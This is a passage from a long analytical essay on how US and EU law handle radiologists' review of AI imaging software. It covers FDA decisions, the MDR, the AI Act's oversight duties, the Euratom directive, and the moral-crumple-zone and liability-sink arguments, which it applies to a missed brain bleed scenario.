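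Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every applicant falls short, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The figure alone doesn't show which reading is right, because a hold might reflect a dangerous flaw or a disagreement over study design. It does undermine the petition's premise that a company with one clearance has learned how to satisfy the special controls without supervision. The FDA also had little political incentive to find fault. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, notes that the agency had a mandate to remove barriers for health AI companies, and that the new head of its digital health center had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

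### Can users detect the problem?

When the FDA considers an exemption, it asks, among other things, whether users would readily notice changes in a device that could affect its safety before those changes cause harm. According to the petition, such changes "are readily detected by users, licensed radiologists", by looking at the images or through routine testing.

The FDA rejected this. According to Carey's account of the letter, a wrong diagnosis may be made and acted on before anyone knows whether the radiologist's interpretation and the software's output match the patient's true condition. The agency gave the example of screening mammography, where the physician often can't tell for certain without a biopsy whether the software was right to mark an area as suspicious.

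The FDA was answering a fairly narrow question about changes to a device, such as an update that makes it miss more cancers. It did not conclude that radiologists generally fail to catch AI errors, which is a question for experiments. But its reasoning applies to any error on an individual scan, whether or not an update caused it. The radiologist compares the software's result with their own reading, without a biopsy result to check either against. A false alarm may lead to a biopsy that shows whether cancer is present, but a cancer missed by both the software and the radiologist does not lead to one.

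The radiologist's review is therefore more like a second opinion than a check against the right answer. It can still be very valuable, and it is reasonable to hold radiologists responsible for doing it carefully. But a signature on a report doesn't show that the radiologist could have caught every error the software made. The FDA's labels are consistent with its letter as long as the radiologist's review is one safeguard among several and doesn't become a reason to drop the others.

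Complaints after sale are a poor substitute for premarket review. The petition stressed how few adverse events people had reported for these devices. According to Aguilar, the FDA replied that failures such as false positives aren't recorded as adverse events, and that premarket review may itself be one reason the numbers are low. The College had also described underreporting, saying that radiologists who disagree with the software rarely report it to the FDA's complaint database and usually just write up their own conclusions. Harrison.ai's statement in November 2026 that it had processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

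The argument about evidence continued after the denial. Harrison.ai now supports a suggestion from the public comments to rely mainly on standalone tests, arguing that reader studies are expensive and that clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". The College had suggested something similar, provided that only physicians who can interpret the images unaided may use the exempted devices. Cheaper testing would probably bring useful products to patients sooner, but reader studies are the main premarket evidence on how people perform with the software. The fact that radiologists check the software's output is a weak reason to stop testing how well they check it.

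### Software that drafts the report

All four device types produce limited outputs, such as a mark, a score or an alert. Other software drafts a whole report, and two such tools, from Aidoc and Harrison.ai, have Breakthrough Device designations from the FDA. Aidoc announced the designation for its tool, First Read, in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai followed in November.

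Breakthrough designation gives a company earlier and more frequent contact with FDA experts and faster review, but it doesn't permit the company to sell the device. By the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorized 185 of the designated devices for marketing, or about 15%. Some of the rest are recent and may still be authorized. The public usually learns of a designation from the company, because the FDA generally can't disclose one before it authorizes the device, as the agency's *Breakthrough Devices Program* explains.

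Neither company appears to have announced a clearance for its drafting software. The FDA has cleared other software built on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports one such clearance in September, but that product is ordinary CADe software, which detects and locates abnormalities.

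Some drafting tools are already on sale. HOPPR's Presto takes findings from AI models chosen by the practice and puts them into the radiologist's report template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Products like this are borderline cases under the FDA's guidance on decision-support software, which the agency revised in January 2026. The National Law Review reproduces one of the guidance's examples, in which software turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary, with a diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to finalize. Such software may not need FDA review, but the example assumes that a radiologist has already read the scan. When the findings come from another AI model, the radiologist may read the draft before reading the scan, even if the program that wrote the draft never processed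 an image.

Reviewing a draft report is a different task from reading a scan with a few marks on it. The radiologist has to check each statement against the image, including the reassuring ones, and then search for anything the draft leaves out. In the head CT example, detection software that misses the bleed leaves the image unmarked, but a drafting program that misses it might write that there is no bleeding, worded as confidently as the correct sentences around it. The draft mostly saves typing if the radiologist forms an opinion from the scan first, but if he reads the draft first, it may influence where he looks and when he stops looking.

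Harrison.ai's early results are promising, but they don't resolve this problem. In a pilot study, showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49%, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. The reduction at Northwestern, where radiologists used drafts in routine work, was about 15%. Drafts surely save some typing, but radiologists may also be spending less time looking at the image. In a separate internal test on 14 important kinds of finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That suggests a large possible benefit, though a finding helps the patient only if the radiologist accepts it into the final report.

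The 63% figure also covers only the radiologist's misses. To test whether radiologists catch the AI's misses, a company could give them drafts that omit known abnormalities and compare how many they add with how many they find when they work without a draft.

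## European rules: intended purpose, human oversight and clinical responsibility

A legal duty for radiologists to check AI output could come from three parts of EU law: the rules for selling medical devices, the AI Act, and a directive on radiation protection. The directive, which dates from 2013 and does not mention AI, comes closest to requiring a human evaluation of each scan. Writers on imaging AI often assume that European law imposes a duty to check the software's output. Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025) write in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* that the final decision rests with the radiologist, who must validate the AI's result, although they also note that Romania, where they practice, has no specific legislation on the subject.

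### The Medical Device Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since May 2021. A manufacturer must put a CE marking on its imaging software before selling it in the EU. As in the United States, the assessment starts from the product's intended purpose, which is what the manufacturer says it is for. The definition, which the European Commission repeats in its guidance on medical software, covers the label, instructions, clinical evaluation and sales material. A company that certifies its software as an aid and then advertises it as a replacement for the radiologist therefore changes what it must prove.

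The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that devices fall into four classes, from I (low) through IIa and IIb to III (high), according to their intended purpose and inherent risk. Under Rule 11, as reproduced on the website Lexaris, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

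Under Rule 11, software's class depends on how much harm a decision based on its output could do, regardless of who makes the decision. The Commission's guidance applies this less strictly. It lists image analysis that diagnoses acute stroke to guide treatment as an example of class III. But it also includes a table in which software that only informs a clinician's decision can fall into class IIa, even when the patient's condition is critical. Because a lower class brings lighter checks, manufacturers have a commercial reason to include a radiologist in the intended purpose.

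From class IIa upward, those checks involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess devices. There were 51 notified bodies under the MDR when the Commission published its proposal in December 2025. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical files, including the clinical evidence. It reviews the file of every class III product, but in classes IIa and IIb it can mostly review the files of representative products. A company may therefore be able to sell a new product in a familiar category before the notified body has examined that product's file, which is closer to what Harrison.ai wanted from the FDA than to what the FDA allows. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would keep this sampling and have notified bodies draw on evidence from earlier assessments.

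This process does not require a physician to look at the output. Annex VIII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines "direct diagnosis" to include a device that provides the diagnosis "by itself". That definition would be strange in a law that required a physician to review every result, although it mainly matters for a neighboring rule on other diagnostic equipment. Vara's certificate also shows that a notified body will accept software that reports some scans on its own.

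European device regulation does not itself require a physician to review AI output. Whether review is required depends on the intended purpose the manufacturer declares. If the manufacturer describes its software as an aid to radiologists, as most do, the clinical evidence and instructions will assume that a radiologist will review the output, and a hospital that lets the software report alone is using it in a way that nobody has assessed. If the manufacturer declares an autonomous purpose and can support it with evidence, physician review is not required.

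The MDR also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on the reviewer to make its product safe. Annex I sets an order of priority for dealing with risks: safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* also requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk of use error and consider users' knowledge, training and working environment. If a company knows that tired radiologists tend to treat an unmarked scan as normal, an instruction to check every scan carefully would be the weakest remedy on that list. The annex does not mention automation bias, but predictable overreliance seems to count as a risk of use error.

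### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does mention automation bias. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, and under the present Rule 11 that covers practically all software that interprets scans. Article 14 then requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

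- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Legally, this oversight requirement is mostly a design specification, although it reads like a job description for the radiologist. The duty falls on the provider, the Act's name for the company that develops the system. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Act defines a deployer as the person or body that uses the system under its own authority. That will normally be the hospital, although a radiologist who owns a private practice could also be a deployer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes deployers as users, which could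 wrongly suggest the radiologist at the screen.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and stop using the system.

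An employed radiologist therefore carries out the oversight, while the manufacturer and the hospital must make it possible. This division is fairer to radiologists than the slogan "human in the loop" suggests. Radiologists can still be sued, though, because the AI Act doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient. National negligence law governs much of that question, and the new Product Liability Directive covers claims against manufacturers. A patient's lawyer could even cite Article 14 against the radiologist, arguing that someone trained to recognize automation bias has less excuse for accepting the software's error.

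### Does a duty to oversee make oversight possible?

Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. This is sensible because no test set covers every kind of patient or scanner, and a product may behave differently after an update. Someone also needs the authority to switch the product off.

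But people with a duty to oversee software are not necessarily able to do so. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025), a systematic review of 38 articles, describes how hard it is for radiologists to validate the reasoning of deep learning systems. Some programs produce a heatmap showing which parts of the image most influenced the result. This can help locate a tumor, but the highlighted area is sometimes diffuse or misleading, and a radiologist may struggle to use it to justify a conclusion in a legal dispute. Only a minority of the articles incorporated such tools, and fewer examined how they fit into clinical work.

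Heatmaps are also little help when the software misses a bleed, because there may be nothing to highlight. A radiologist who is aware of automation bias might search the scan again, but still wouldn't know where to look.

Article 14 of the Act partly addresses this objection by requiring that people can oversee the system effectively. If competent radiologists cannot do so, however carefully they try, the manufacturer has arguably failed to comply. To enforce this, notified bodies would have to ask for evidence that reviewers catch the system's errors, and not just check that the product has an override button and a warning about overreliance. It is not yet clear whether they will.

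Article 26 is vaguer about the hospital's duties. It requires "support" for the people who oversee the system but sets no minimum reading time or maximum caseload, and it leaves hospitals free to organize their own resources. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software and then expect him to finish a head CT in a minute. He would arguably lack the necessary support, but a regulator would have to make that argument separately for each scan and each hospital.

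### Later dates and a pending revision

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Garrigues. It moved the original Act's compliance deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products back a year, to August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products.

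Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A manufacturer that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The rest were still in development, so manufacturers had no harmonized standard for effective oversight of an imaging product.

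According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules generally apply to such a system only after its manufacturer significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore still be using an older triage product in 2029 that is not subject to the Act's oversight requirements.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The requirements would have applied only if the Commission reintroduced them through a further legal act, and it had drafted none, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on March 26, 2026, Medical Device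 Network reported, but Parliament and the member states dropped it in the final negotiations on the Omnibus. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* describes the compromise of May 7, which keeps AI devices under the full set of high-risk duties but lets the Commission limit those duties where device law gives equivalent protection.

The question may come back, because the Commission's wider revision of the MDR is still before Parliament. Taylor Wessing (2026) expected that revision to become the main forum for settling the overlap between the two laws. Parliament's health committee has since approved the revision (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), largely retaining the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de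 los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 2026) announced a vote in Parliament for December. After that, Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

The revision would also rewrite Rule 11. Medical software that provides a clinical benefit would start in class I, where a manufacturer generally needs no notified body, and would move to a higher class only in listed situations. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would end up in class I, since the exceptions are broad enough to put software for "non-serious situations" in class IIa. Software for detecting bleeds inside the skull would presumably stay well above class I. But any imaging AI in class I would lose both notified-body review and the AI Act's high-risk safeguards, because a device is high-risk under the Act only if it needs a notified body.

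Other changes would reduce routine checks on manufacturers. Certificates could run indefinitely, with periodic reviews, instead of expiring after at most five years. Manufacturers of class IIa devices would update their safety reports only when necessary instead of every two years. The Commission argues that unpredictable certification and excessive costs lead companies to withdraw or delay products, which also hurts patients. That is a fair argument, but if nobody replaces the lost checks, hospitals and radiologists will have to catch more problems themselves. The American College of Radiology raised the same concern about the Harrison.ai petition.

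### Clinical responsibility for radiation

Article 57 of *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) requires member states to ensure that every medical exposure to ionizing radiation, such as the X-rays in a CT scanner, takes place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to take that responsibility, so the person need not be a radiologist. In the UK, for example, specially trained radiographers report many X-rays. A manufacturer cannot remove the requirement for a practitioner by changing its product's intended purpose.

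In EUR-Lex's consolidated text of the directive (2014), clinical responsibility extends well beyond the radiation dose. It includes deciding that the exposure is justified, obtaining information from earlier examinations where appropriate, and "clinical evaluation of the outcome". It makes sense for a law about radiation to cover evaluation, because X-rays carry a small risk and the patient gets nothing in return if nobody competent evaluates the image.

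The directive could be more restrictive than device law. The MDR regulates what a company may sell, and a CE marking shows that the product meets the requirements for its intended purpose. The directive covers what happens to a particular patient, however good the software is. It also refers to responsibility for "individual medical exposures", which makes it difficult to argue that a head of department can fulfil the duty by approving the software once and leaving it to report thousands of scans.

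There are two possible arguments against this reading. First, a practitioner can be responsible for an evaluation without carrying it out personally, just as a senior doctor can be responsible for a trainee's work. A hospital might then argue that a named practitioner takes responsibility for every result the software issues while looking at only a few of the images. Second, the directive lets practitioners delegate the "practical aspects" of a procedure, which include "image processing", so a company could try to describe AI reading that way. This second argument seems weak for software that issues a result, because the definition lists practical aspects separately from the evaluation of the outcome, and the directive's provision for delegation is meant for people.

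A directive, unlike a regulation, works mainly through the national laws that implement it, so the answer may vary across Europe. The UK implemented this one before it left the EU, in its Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017. These require the employer, usually the hospital, to take steps to ensure that the clinical evaluation of each exposure's outcome is recorded, although an individual does the evaluating. They do not mention AI. A country that wanted autonomous reading could clarify who, if anyone, must look at the image. Until it does, a hospital that buys certified autonomous software for mammograms or chest X-rays can't assume from the certificate that no one has to look at the images.

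The directive does not cover MRI or ultrasound because neither uses ionizing radiation, which it defines as particles or electromagnetic waves with a wavelength of 100 nanometers or less that can produce ions. MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves, whose wavelengths are measured in meters, and ultrasound uses sound. This boundary follows from the directive's purpose, which is to protect people from radiation. It makes little sense as a rule about AI, since an AI error on an MRI scan can harm a patient as badly as one on a CT scan.

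### The small bleed in a European hospital

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with the small bleed goes to an EU hospital in late 2028, and the hospital has just bought a new product to which the AI Act fully applies. Each version of her case raises different issues under the three laws.

| Version | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act | Euratom directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unflagged scan | Whether the manufacturer tested for thin bleeds and disclosed the risk of missing them | Whether the hospital followed the instructions and monitored the software | A practitioner evaluated the scan, five hours late |
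| The double miss | Whether the software misses more bleeds than the evidence suggested | Whether the radiologist had the training, authority and support to oversee it | A practitioner evaluated the scan, wrongly |
| The dismissed mark | Whether false alarms are more common than the evidence suggested | The radiologist must be able to overrule the software, even when it is right | A practitioner evaluated the scan, wrongly |
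| The unread scan | Whether the intended purpose includes reporting head CTs alone | Whether the instructions allow this use, and whether staff can monitor and stop the software | Apparently no practitioner evaluated the scan |

In the double miss, everyone may have complied with all three laws. The manufacturer may have disclosed an accurate miss rate, the hospital may have assigned a trained radiologist with enough time, and the radiologist did evaluate the scan. The woman still has brain damage, and a court would have to decide under national law whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. Compliance is therefore a poor guide to who should pay, but checking it can help identify who else might be responsible. If the woman's lawyer finds in the hospital's logs that the radiologist had one minute per scan, she has an argument against the hospital as well as against him.

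When the software fails to flag an urgent scan, the radiologist has no output to overrule, which leaves a gap in human oversight. Only the hospital can oversee this kind of failure, by auditing how long unflagged scans wait and how many turn out to be urgent.

The details matter most in the case of the unread scan. If the manufacturer sold the software as an aid, the hospital used it outside its intended purpose and probably breached Article 26 by ignoring the instructions. Neither problem would arise if a notified body had certified the software to report head CTs on its own. The AI Act requires oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, which staff might provide by monitoring results across many patients. The main remaining obstacle would be the radiation directive, which would not apply if the woman had had an MRI instead.

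## The critics' position: moral crumple zone and liability sink

In the double miss, the manufacturer, the hospital and the radiologist may all have obeyed the rules, but the patient still has brain damage. Critics of physician review predict that the radiologist will be held responsible. They rely on two ideas from outside radiology. "Moral crumple zone" comes from research on accidents in aircraft and nuclear power stations, and "liability sink" comes from a paper about software that recommends treatments.

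### Air France Flight 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, people can blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Pilots steer the plane, an Airbus A330, through a computer that normally overrides any command that would make it stall, meaning that the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. During the flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without their readings, and the plane switched to a mode without stall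 protection.

Control passed to two fairly junior pilots who had done most of their flying in Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. One of them pulled back on his stick and raised the nose, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. The other pushed forward, but neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was doing. Once the angle was extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

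The pilots made a serious mistake that they had time to correct. Elish doesn't deny this, but she argues that many other people had shaped the situation. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane. The official investigation listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's response among the causes. American news coverage nevertheless concentrated on the pilots' confusion, and a typical CNN report mentioned Airbus's knowledge of the icing problem only in its second half.

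Elish traces this partly to the rules. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. An autopilot's certification treats it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. No certification covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. Imaging AI is better off in this respect because the FDA does ask for tests of readers and software together for detection and diagnostic products. But similar reasoning can apply when the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed. If the software misses bleeds no more often than its manufacturer disclosed, it has performed as expected, and the failure is attributed to the radiologist.

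Blame for the Flight 447 crash later shifted from the pilots to the airline and the manufacturer. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company €225,000. The ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal in which a lower court had found imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The verdict came almost 17 years after a crash that killed the pilots, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat an operator who survived, but it does suggest that a crumple zone can be temporary. Elish expects the effect to appear mainly right after a highly publicized accident.

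Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerized radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians, who could learn of a malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. Inquiries had already traced the fault by the time the public heard of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose. Missed findings in radiology also tend to come to light slowly and without headlines, which should favor a fairer allocation of blame. But radiologists are worse placed than those technicians in one way, because the scan stays on file and a bleed that was easy to overlook can seem obvious to someone who knows where it is.

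### The easiest person to sue

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about legal liability, mainly in England. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, describes himself in his declaration of competing interests as "a potential liability sink".

The paper starts from the usual design of decision-support software, which takes electronic data about a patient and recommends a treatment, such as starting a person with diabetes on insulin. The doctor, who can also examine and talk to the patient, accepts the recommendation or replaces it with their own decision. Companies have a reason to prefer this design, since software that supports a clinician is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that diagnoses. Guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in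 England also requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision.

The doctor cannot see how the software reached its recommendation. They may not know, for example, that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may still make them doubt their own assessment. Lawton and colleagues argue that deciding first and consulting the software afterwards avoids this problem only when the doctor and the software agree. If they disagree, the doctor must still choose whether to follow a recommendation they can't examine.

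If a patient is harmed, Lawton and colleagues write, the doctor is "a softer target" than anyone further up the chain. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence than a claim against the manufacturer, which requires proving a defect in opaque software. Vicarious liability makes the employer responsible too, so the patient can expect a defendant with enough money to pay. Lawton and colleagues compare the doctor to a heat sink, the part of a machine that draws heat away from other components.

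The comparison needs care because the doctor often doesn't pay the damages. An NHS hospital normally covers them for its employees, but it is vicariously liable only if the employee is found negligent. The doctor is then held legally at fault even though the employer pays. Doctors in private practice, who arrange their own insurance or indemnity, are more exposed.

Doctors involved in an error that harms a patient can also become "second victims", who may suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress and sometimes die by suicide. They often feel responsible even when the organization is at fault. According to Lawton and colleagues, many cope by learning from the error and changing how they work. When the error came from software that nobody can explain, they may learn little except not to trust it. This worry is plausible for radiologists too, although they can go back to the image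 and study what they missed.

Lawton and colleagues describe no lawsuit in which a clinician paid for an AI's mistake. Two years later, Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) still relied on hypothetical cases, explaining that negligence claims take years to emerge. In one case, a 64-year-old man with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray, and the AI highlights nothing. The radiologist, reassured, attributes a prominent shadow to the aorta. Six months later the man has advanced lung cancer, and a second look at the first X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have prompted more tests. Medical Protection defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but it still concludes that both the radiologist and the manufacturer should be liable.

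People's expectations already fit the theory. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes consultations that a research team staged between real clinicians using mock AI tools and actors playing patients. All the clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable, whatever happened. The consultations concerned diabetes and childbirth rather than radiology, and a shared belief about the law doesn't show that the law works that way. The belief may still affect whom patients sue.

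### Blame, damages and gaps

The blame in a moral crumple zone and the legal liability in a liability sink often fall on the same person, but they don't have to. A hospital might settle a claim without argument while the patient's family and the radiologist's colleagues still blame him. A court might also find a radiologist negligent when nobody thinks badly of him, since a good doctor can fall below the standard of care on a bad night. Elish confines her argument to public perceptions, particularly in the United States, but warns that these perceptions can influence official reports and courts, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

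Both ideas differ from a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. If the manufacturer tested its software well and disclosed its weaknesses, the hospital monitored it, and the radiologist searched the scan properly but the bleed was too faint for him to see, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But in a crumple zone, somebody does get blamed, and other people usually deserve a share of the blame. Elish connects the crumple zone to the gap by suggesting that operators absorb responsibility when control is so widely spread that nobody else clearly holds it.

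Porter and colleagues doubt that responsibility can "evaporate", and want to trace it back to the people and institutions that built, approved and deployed the system. That seems a good way to begin an investigation, but it is too strong as a claim about every case, because careful medicine without AI also produces injuries for which nobody is to blame. If the faint bleed is one of these, blaming the manufacturer would be as unfair as blaming the radiologist, though the patient may still have a good claim to compensation.

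### Three conditions

None of these critics sets out the charge as a test that one could apply to a particular scan. Their arguments suggest three conditions, and this reconstruction goes a little beyond what any of them wrote:

1. People or courts make the radiologist answer for the error.
2. The radiologist had no fair chance to prevent it.
3. Those who did have a chance to prevent it escape.

A radiologist has a fair chance to prevent harm if a competent reader, with the time and information available, could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. A theoretical chance is not enough. Lawton and colleagues mention Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The driver was in charge at the moment of the crash, but no driver could have done anything useful in that time.

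The third condition can hold without the second. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off in that mode. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber faced no charges. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. A radiologist who skims scans because the software usually catches things is in a similar position. He deserves his share of the blame, but he can object that the people who set his workload bear none.

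In the head CT example, when triage software fails to flag the scan, the radiologist has no fair chance to prevent the delay, because nothing distinguishes this scan from the others in the queue. The family may well blame him, because his name is on a report that came five hours late. A negligence claim against him would be weak, however, because he read the scan correctly and, unless he ignored some other sign of urgency, breached no duty. If the hospital had told staff that unflagged scans could wait, and its managers now let the family think he was slow, all three conditions would hold for blame, and he would be in a moral crumple zone, though not much of a liability sink.

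The critics' charge fails, however, when a radiologist dismisses a correct mark. The software pointed to the bleed, and the radiologist had the image in front of him and could have looked again. He must answer for the error, but he had a fair chance to prevent it, and nobody with a better chance has escaped responsibility. The charge would regain some force if the software raised so many false alarms that no one could investigate them all, since the manufacturer or the hospital could then have changed the settings. Even so, a radiologist who overrules a correct warning has exercised the judgment that physician review is meant to provide.

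The double miss is the contested case. The radiologist signed the report, so the first condition probably holds, at least for blame. The second depends on evidence about how often a competent reader finds what the software missed, and whether an unmarked image makes the reader search less carefully. The third depends on how hard it is to recover money from manufacturers and hospitals.

With the unread scan, there may be no radiologist to blame, and the danger is closer to a responsibility gap. That would change if the hospital made a radiologist formally responsible for every result the software issued, as some European hospitals might be tempted to do to satisfy the radiation directive. If the software then missed the bleed and the family sued that radiologist, this would be the clearest liability sink of the four, because he would be answering for a scan he was never meant to see.

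### What defenders can say in reply

Radiologists have always relied on machines they did not design. Every day they sign reports based on CT images, which software produces from X-ray measurements in ways few radiologists could explain in detail. So a tool's opacity alone can't make it unfair to hold its user responsible. Lawton and colleagues in effect concede this when they compare the designs they favor to the automated analysis of heart tracings, whose workings doctors can't easily inspect either.

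But this reply also supports the critics. If a scanner had a hidden fault that erased small bleeds from the image, few people would blame the radiologist for missing them. Medical Protection asks for the same clarity about AI as doctors have about defective physical equipment. It seems fair to hold a user responsible for a report based on a machine when they can recognize the machine's typical failures, and much less fair otherwise.

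A better reply is that the radiologist sees the same image as the AI. A doctor who receives a risk score calculated from thousands of records may have no independent way to check it, but a radiologist can look for the bleed directly, without knowing how the software works. Radiology AI differs in this way from the decision-support tools that worry Lawton and colleagues, which explains why the American College of Radiology wants users to be physicians who could do the same task unaided. But this doesn't help with an unflagged scan that nobody has looked at yet. Having the information also isn't always enough. Elish grants that the pilots of Flight 447 had sufficient information to react, but argues that the system had left them badly placed to use it. The same may be true of a radiologist who has a minute per scan and is looking at an unmarked image.

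Defenders can add that a radiologist who doesn't trust the software can ignore it, and that one who uses it to save time should accept its risks. This argument is persuasive for radiologists who own their practice and select its products. But an employed radiologist often has no say in the purchase, and the hospital may have set the workload on the assumption that everyone uses the software. Ignoring the software also carries legal risk. According to Medical Protection, doctors who reject a correct output may face an allegation of negligence, while those who follow a wrong one become the obvious target for a claim. Doctors run the same two risks with a colleague's advice, but they can ask the colleague to explain it.

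### Software that informs and software that writes

Radiology is not the main target of the liability sink paper. Lawton and colleagues prefer software that gives clinicians information, such as the likely effects of different treatments, and leaves them to reach the decision with the patient. They consider most current radiology AI similar, because it highlights areas and possible diagnoses "without directly completing the report". They think clinicians remain liable under such designs, but can accept that liability more comfortably when they understand the decision and have real control over it.

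This description suits software that marks possible findings or scores them. It suits triage software less well, because moving a scan up the queue is an action that the radiologist neither accepts nor replaces. Even for detection software it may be too generous, because although a mark is information, the absence of one can work like a recommendation to move on.

Report drafting removes much of the distinction. A drafting program completes the report, subject to the radiologist's corrections, so it doesn't meet the terms on which Lawton and colleagues were content with AI in radiology. In some ways a draft is still better than their standard case, a treatment recommendation that the doctor accepts or rejects. The radiologist can change one sentence and keep the rest, and can check each claim against the image. Radiologists at Northwestern did more than accept or reject the drafts; they edited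 them heavily. But a treatment recommendation at least shows the doctor that there is a decision to make. When a draft omits a bleed, nothing in it alerts the radiologist to the question, and by signing the report he accepts a decision that he may not know the software has made.

Whether drafting turns radiologists into liability sinks will therefore depend a good deal on whether they read the scan before the draft. If they read the draft first and the hospital expects a signature within seconds, the arrangement is the same one that Lawton and colleagues criticized, except that the radiologist has a longer text to accept.

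### How legal exposure changes the use of AI

Fear of liability can cause harm before anyone sues. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about a realistic but non-working mock-up of an AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. The physicians described how they would use it while treating a patient in a large hospital. The title quotes one of them on being the prescribing physician.

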